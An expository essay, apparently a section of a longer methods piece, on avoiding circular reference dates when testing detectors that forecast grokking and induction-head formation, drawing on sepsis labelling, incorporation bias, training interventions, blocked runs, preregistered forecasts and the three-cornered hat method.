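The operationalist is right that every reference date needs some rule. The first step at 95 percent test accuracy is as much a convention as a plateau in the local learning coefficient (LLC). A conventional reference date becomes circular only when the detector uses the same signal. A detector that fires when test accuracy reaches 95 percent will match the accuracy-based date by definition, while one based on the weight norm could fire too early or too late.

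### Sepsis prediction and diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues, 2019) examines models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospital records rarely show exactly when sepsis began, so researchers often compute the labels from the patient's measurements. One rule, for an inflammatory state that can precede severe sepsis, requires two of four signs. A patient with a heart rate above 90 and more than 20 breaths per minute meets it.

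The models receive the same measurements that the rule uses, so they can score well by learning the rule, even if it is a poor guide to who is ill. Schamoni and colleagues call this "inherently circular" and compare it to checking the law of the lever on a seesaw. The test requires knowing how much the people on the seesaw weigh. Weighing them on a beam balance would presuppose the law, because a beam balance is itself a lever, so they have to be weighed in a way that doesn't depend on it, such as on a spring scale.

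For an independent comparison, Schamoni and colleagues asked senior intensive-care doctors to judge each patient's condition every day without strictly following the official criteria. When two doctors judged the same patients, they agreed almost perfectly on who had sepsis, scoring 0.94 out of 1. The doctors' agreement with automatically computed labels was only 0.34 on a similar scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model that reproduced the automatic labels perfectly would therefore have agreed only weakly with the doctors.

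The doctors' judgments aren't fully independent of the models' inputs, because doctors also look at heart rates and temperatures. Their close agreement with each other doesn't prove them right, since colleagues in one hospital may share habits of diagnosis. But the doctors can also use other knowledge of the patient, so a model can't match their judgments just by reproducing a fixed formula.

In studies of diagnostic tests, a related error called incorporation bias occurs when the test under study helps decide which patients count as ill. Suppose a test wrongly flags 80 of 800 healthy patients. If researchers count a patient as ill whenever either the test or a separate examination is positive, all 80 false positives are counted as correct diagnoses. The test then seems to make no false alarms, but so would a coin toss under the same rule. If researchers instead require both results to be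 positive, the test seems to miss no ill patients.

The same bias affects a reference date that combines several signals, such as the boundary at epoch 9,400 that Nanda and colleagues placed where several curves bend. If the reference is the average of the dates from four signals, including the detector's own, the detector's apparent timing error is three quarters of the distance between its date and the average of the other three. With two signals, the apparent error is half its distance from the other date, and with only the detector's own signal, it is zero.

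## Checks that do not depend on the detector's signal

The simplest remedy for incorporation bias is to set the reference date without the detector's signal. This isn't enough if the remaining signals share its errors. Researchers can get more independent evidence by changing the training, or by building networks that can't acquire the ability.

### Freezing the weight norm

The formula in the preprint *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* predicts grokking from the squared weight norm. It could fit well even if the norm and test accuracy only happened to change together. To test whether the norm matters, the experimenters divided twelve runs into four groups and treated three of them differently as soon as training accuracy reached 99 percent. They also measured how far the direction of the weights, taken as one long vector, turned after that point.

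| Treatment | Squared norm afterwards | Turn in direction | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Past 47 degrees | 3 of 3 |
| Multiply all weights by 0.9 once | Drops 19 percent, then keeps falling | Past 47 degrees | 3 of 3 |
| Freeze the norm | Constant | About 13 degrees | 0 of 3 |
| Remove weight decay | Grows | About 10 degrees | 0 of 3 |

In some runs, rescaling the weights after every step kept their norm frozen. The three untreated runs grokked after roughly 2,000 to 4,000 steps, while the six runs with a frozen norm or no weight decay had not grokked after 30,000. If neither treatment had any effect and exactly three of the nine runs grokked, the chance that those three would be the untreated ones is 1 in 84.

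This rules out the possibility that the norm and accuracy agree only because their measurements share an error. The experimenters chose which runs to treat, and an error in measuring the norm can't stop a network from generalizing. The result is good evidence that the norm, or something tied to its fall, has to change for the network to generalize.

The experimenters froze the squared norm near 11,800, and the runs failed to generalize. This does not show that the network generalizes when the squared norm crosses 2,501, the formula's critical value, because the runs would also have failed if the critical value were 8,000. The 2,501 figure itself comes from test accuracy. Freezing the squared norm at several lower levels would test when the transition happens. If 2,501 is critical, runs frozen at 2,600 should fail and runs frozen at 2,400 should grok.

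The runs with rescaled weights cast doubt on the idea that the norm alone determines when the transition happens. According to the formula, a 19 percent drop in the squared norm should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. Instead, the median delay was 80 steps longer, with a 95 percent interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer. Three pairs of runs are too few to rule out a modest speed-up. The preprint's explanation is that the weights also have to turn by about 47 degrees, and multiplying every weight by 0.9 doesn't change their direction. Freezing the norm nearly stopped this turning as well, so that experiment can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of direction.

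Golwala also changed training, but used the detector to choose when. The detector, ILDR, compares the distance between answer classes with the spread inside them. When its alarm fired, he cut the weight decay to a tenth. Grokking then came at step 16,267 on average over three seeds, compared with 5,567 without the change. He takes this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition underlying generalization.

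But the experiment changed weight decay, not ILDR. Removing weight decay at memorization, long before any ILDR alarm, also prevented grokking in the first-passage runs. To show that the alarm's timing matters, Golwala would have to make the same change to weight decay at other steps and find a different effect.

### Switching the data

Dong controlled when induction became learnable by choosing when to add repeated passages to a Pythia model's plain training text. Induction formed after this switch in all ten runs with enough repetition, and it never formed without the switch. Two networks he trained from random weights also acquired induction about 700 steps after a switch, so the effect doesn't depend on starting from a public model.

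The date of the switch doesn't come from any signal, so it can't share a detector's errors. Induction can't appear before the switch, so any earlier alarm counts as a false alarm for that skill.

The switch doesn't determine when the network learns the skill. The table shows the average learning dates over five seeds, counted from the start of continued training.

| Step of the switch | Wait until induction | Date of induction |
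|---|---|---|
| 0 | 506 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 | 1,708 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 | 2,315 |

Moving the switch from step 0 to step 600 delayed induction by 1,202 steps, but moving it another 600 steps delayed induction by only 607 more. The time between the switch and induction therefore has to be measured, and Dong measured it with the prefix-matching score. For the period after the switch, using this measurement to check a detector based on the same attention scores is again circular.

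A switch in the training data can also trigger a detector directly. Repeated passages change the training loss as soon as they enter the mix, so a detector based on the loss might respond before the network has learned anything from them. Dong's mixes with fewer repeated passages would make a good control. None of twelve runs acquired induction when repeated passages made up 26 percent of the text or less, while four of five did at 28 percent. A detector that fires after a switch to either kind of mix is probably responding to the change in data rather than to the acquisition of induction.

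Howe found this kind of error in his grokking experiments. A probe that needed no correct answers seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before a network generalized. On new runs, it also fired in networks that never generalized, and he concluded that it had mostly been detecting his own interventions in training.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Researchers usually count false alarms in runs where the transition didn't happen, but such a run may just have stopped too early. Howe avoided this problem by training 33 networks that could not acquire induction, so any alarm was false regardless of the signals. Some of the networks had only one layer, and induction normally needs two. Others trained on text without repetitions, so they had nothing to learn induction from.

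Blocked runs are a hard test only if they look like successful ones. In Howe's first artificial language, the previous-token head never formed without repetition. Its score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the alarm threshold of 0.10, so the alarm did not fire in any of the ten runs. In his second language, where the preceding token is informative even without repetition, the head did form, and the same alarm fired in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

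A combined rule did much better. It fires only when the head's score and an early, gradual behavioral signal both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction was possible, it fired a median of 1,900 steps before induction and ranked the runs in the correct order. Ten blocked runs are still a small sample, since a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 26 percent would raise no false alarms in ten runs about 5 percent of the time.

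The early behavioral signal may bring back some circularity. Howe dates induction by the copy advantage, and the early signal is probably the same quantity at a different level. His paper doesn't define the signal, but the copy advantage is the only behavioral measure it names.

If the alarm and the event are both measured from copying, the absence of false alarms follows partly from the rule's design. A network that can't copy has no lasting copy advantage, so a rule that requires one will rarely fire on it. The overlap could also partly explain the rule's accurate timing, because the alarm and the event would be two points on the same curve. It can't be the whole explanation, since in the first language the early rise in copying was almost unrelated to the date of the jump. The combined rule may still be a useful early warning, but part of its success would come from waiting until the network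 has started to copy.

In the second language, Howe also tested a rule that avoids this overlap. It fires on the early rise of the induction score, which measures attention rather than copying. This rule also raised no false alarms, and its rank correlation with the date of induction was 0.988, but it gave about 1,350 fewer steps of warning than the rule with the overlap.

Blocked runs can't test a detector's timing, because they contain no transition to compare with the alarm. They also count as negatives only for the ability that the researcher blocked. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained language models without any loss on tokens that induction heads could predict. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads and didn't show the usual abrupt change, but they still learned in-context tasks whose answers don't appear in the text. An alarm in such a model would be false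 for copying but might be correct for in-context learning. Even the negative label for copying is uncertain, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it.

### Rules fixed in advance

Detectors can also look good because researchers adjusted them until they matched the reference. To prevent this, Howe published his forecast before he trained the test networks. He predicted that induction would follow the previous-token alarm by 825 to 1,125 steps, an interval he had made wide enough that it should contain about 90 percent of the dates.

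| Test | What was new | Dates inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wider network, less repetitive text | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |

Nobody can choose a rule because it matches runs that don't exist yet, so these tests remove the circularity that comes from choosing a rule to fit the results. With 19 of 20 dates inside the interval, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 percent. Howe recorded the rules in his own public code repository rather than with an independent registry, so readers have to rely on the repository's time stamps.

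A rule can pass a blind test even when its trigger and its prediction rely on the same signal. Suppose a rule fires when test accuracy reaches 90 percent and predicts that accuracy will reach 95 percent within the next 300 to 450 steps. On a logistic curve, the prediction is correct whenever the time constant is between about 400 and 600 steps. The rule could pass blind tests on hundreds of new networks, but this would show only that rising accuracy tends to keep rising. Howe's rule is better because it uses attention to predict copying.

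Choosing a test in advance doesn't make it a good test. Howe had planned to compare detectors only by how well they ranked the runs, which would have hidden how little warning the training-loss rule gave. He now reports both the correlation and the lead time.

The fixed interval also fails when training runs at a different speed. After finding that a lower learning rate lengthened the gap between the alarm and induction, Howe switched to a ratio and predicted that induction would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. All five runs at a new learning rate fell inside this range. However, the range is much easier to hit. For an alarm at step 5,000, it spans steps 5,550 to 6,800, more than four times the width of the fixed interval.

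### Comparing three dates

People who build atomic clocks can't compare a clock with the true time. With three clocks, they can estimate each clock's error from the differences between pairs, which is called the three-cornered hat method. Applying this method to training transitions is an illustration here, not an established practice.

Suppose test accuracy, the weight norm and effective rank each date the same transition in many runs, with typical errors of 300, 500 and 400 steps. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two dates is the sum of their variances:

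- accuracy and norm: 300² + 500² = 340,000
- accuracy and rank: 300² + 400² = 250,000
- norm and rank: 500² + 400² = 410,000

A researcher can observe these three differences without knowing the true date. Adding the two that involve accuracy, subtracting the third and halving the result leaves the variance of the accuracy date:

(340,000 + 250,000 − 410,000) / 2 = 90,000.

The square root is 300 steps, which is the correct error. The same calculation recovers the other two.

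The norm and the rank are both computed from the weights, so their errors could easily be correlated. The table shows the effect on the estimates.

| Date | True error | Estimate if the norm and rank errors correlate at 0.7 | Estimate if they correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 300 | 480 | 520 |
| Weight norm | 500 | 332 | 265 |
| Effective rank | 400 | 141 | None (variance −20,000) |

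Two dates that share an error differ less from each other, so the method attributes most of the disagreement to the third. If the errors in the norm and rank dates have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance is 0.9 × 500 × 400 = 180,000. The method subtracts this amount from the estimated error variance of each of those dates and adds it to that of the accuracy date. As a result, the accuracy date appears to be the worst when it is actually the best, while the other two keep their order.

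A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate of −20,000 must be wrong. In this example, an estimate turns negative only when the correlation is above 0.8. At 0.7, all three estimates look plausible, but the ranking is just as wrong. A negative value is therefore a reason to reject the comparison, but positive values do not prove that the errors are independent.

The method can't detect a constant offset. If the accuracy date were always 2,000 steps late, the differences would shift by 2,000 steps and their variances would stay the same. The method also assumes that all three signals date the same event.

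The eight runs in which Golwala dated grokking by accuracy, ILDR and the weight norm show how this assumption can fail. Applied to his published dates, the method gives errors of about 325 steps for ILDR and 283 for the weight norm, but a variance of about −34,000 for accuracy. The variance is negative because runs with a longer gap between the ILDR alarm and the accuracy date also tended to have a longer gap between the accuracy date and the fall in the norm. The three signals may mark successive stages, with some networks going through all of them more slowly. The negative value could also be due to chance, since leaving out a single run shrinks it to −10,000.

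### Reporting one run

The following procedure uses another of Golwala's results, his run with seed 1. The network learned multiplication modulo 97, and he measured it every 100 steps.

1. Name the signal and the rule. The main reference date is the first checkpoint at which accuracy on withheld pairs exceeds 95 percent, which is step 5,400. "Grokking occurred at step 5,400" would leave out both choices.

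2. Give an interval. The crossing happened after step 5,300 and no later than step 5,400. The ILDR alarm belongs to the interval from 4,300 to 4,400, so its lead is between 900 and 1,100 steps.

3. List what the detector and the reference share. ILDR uses up to 1,500 of the withheld pairs that also determine accuracy. The weight norm doesn't use them, but it comes from the same weights. Golwala chose the alarm thresholds on one separate seed and then kept them fixed, which limits the risk of selection.

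4. Leave the signal that defines the reference out of the contest. When accuracy sets the date, no accuracy-based detector gets a score. When the weight norm sets it, the weight-norm detector drops out.

5. Score every remaining detector against every reference date. This run has no date for a circuit, so the references are the accuracy date, the ILDR date and the step at which the weight norm fell below 75 percent of its value at step 3,000.

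The table also includes a detector that fires when a moving average of the gradient falls below half its value at step 3,000. A positive number means the detector fired before the reference date. Each figure could be off by up to 100 steps in either direction.

| Detector | Accuracy date (5,400) | ILDR date (4,400) | Weight-norm date (5,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient average | 2,300 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
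| ILDR | 1,000 | Excluded | 1,300 |
| Test accuracy | Excluded | −1,000 | 300 |
| Weight norm | −300 | −1,300 | Excluded |

The gradient average has the longest lead in every column because of the alarm rule. Its baseline comes from step 3,000, and it fired at step 3,100, the first checkpoint at which it could. It did the same in two other runs, but in four of the eight it fired more than 4,000 steps after the accuracy date. The shared baseline can also hide a lead. When Golwala trained on 40 percent of the pairs, the network passed 95 percent accuracy at step 3,000, and the ILDR alarm came 500 steps later. He explains the missing lead by saying that with more data the representation reorganizes at almost the same time as the network generalizes. But no alarm could have fired before step 3,000, so the run would have shown no lead even if the representation had changed first.

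Some runs should get no date for a signal. The audit software described in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* flags runs that end before a measure has settled. It gives no verdict if too few usable settings remain to establish an order of events. Its author tested the software on nine artificial cases with known answers and found that one version had become overconfident.

The table for seed 1 also gives no information about false alarms, because this network did generalize. Golwala reports no runs built to fail, so ILDR's false-alarm rate remains unknown. A full report would repeat the table for every seed and add the share of blocked runs in which each detector fired.
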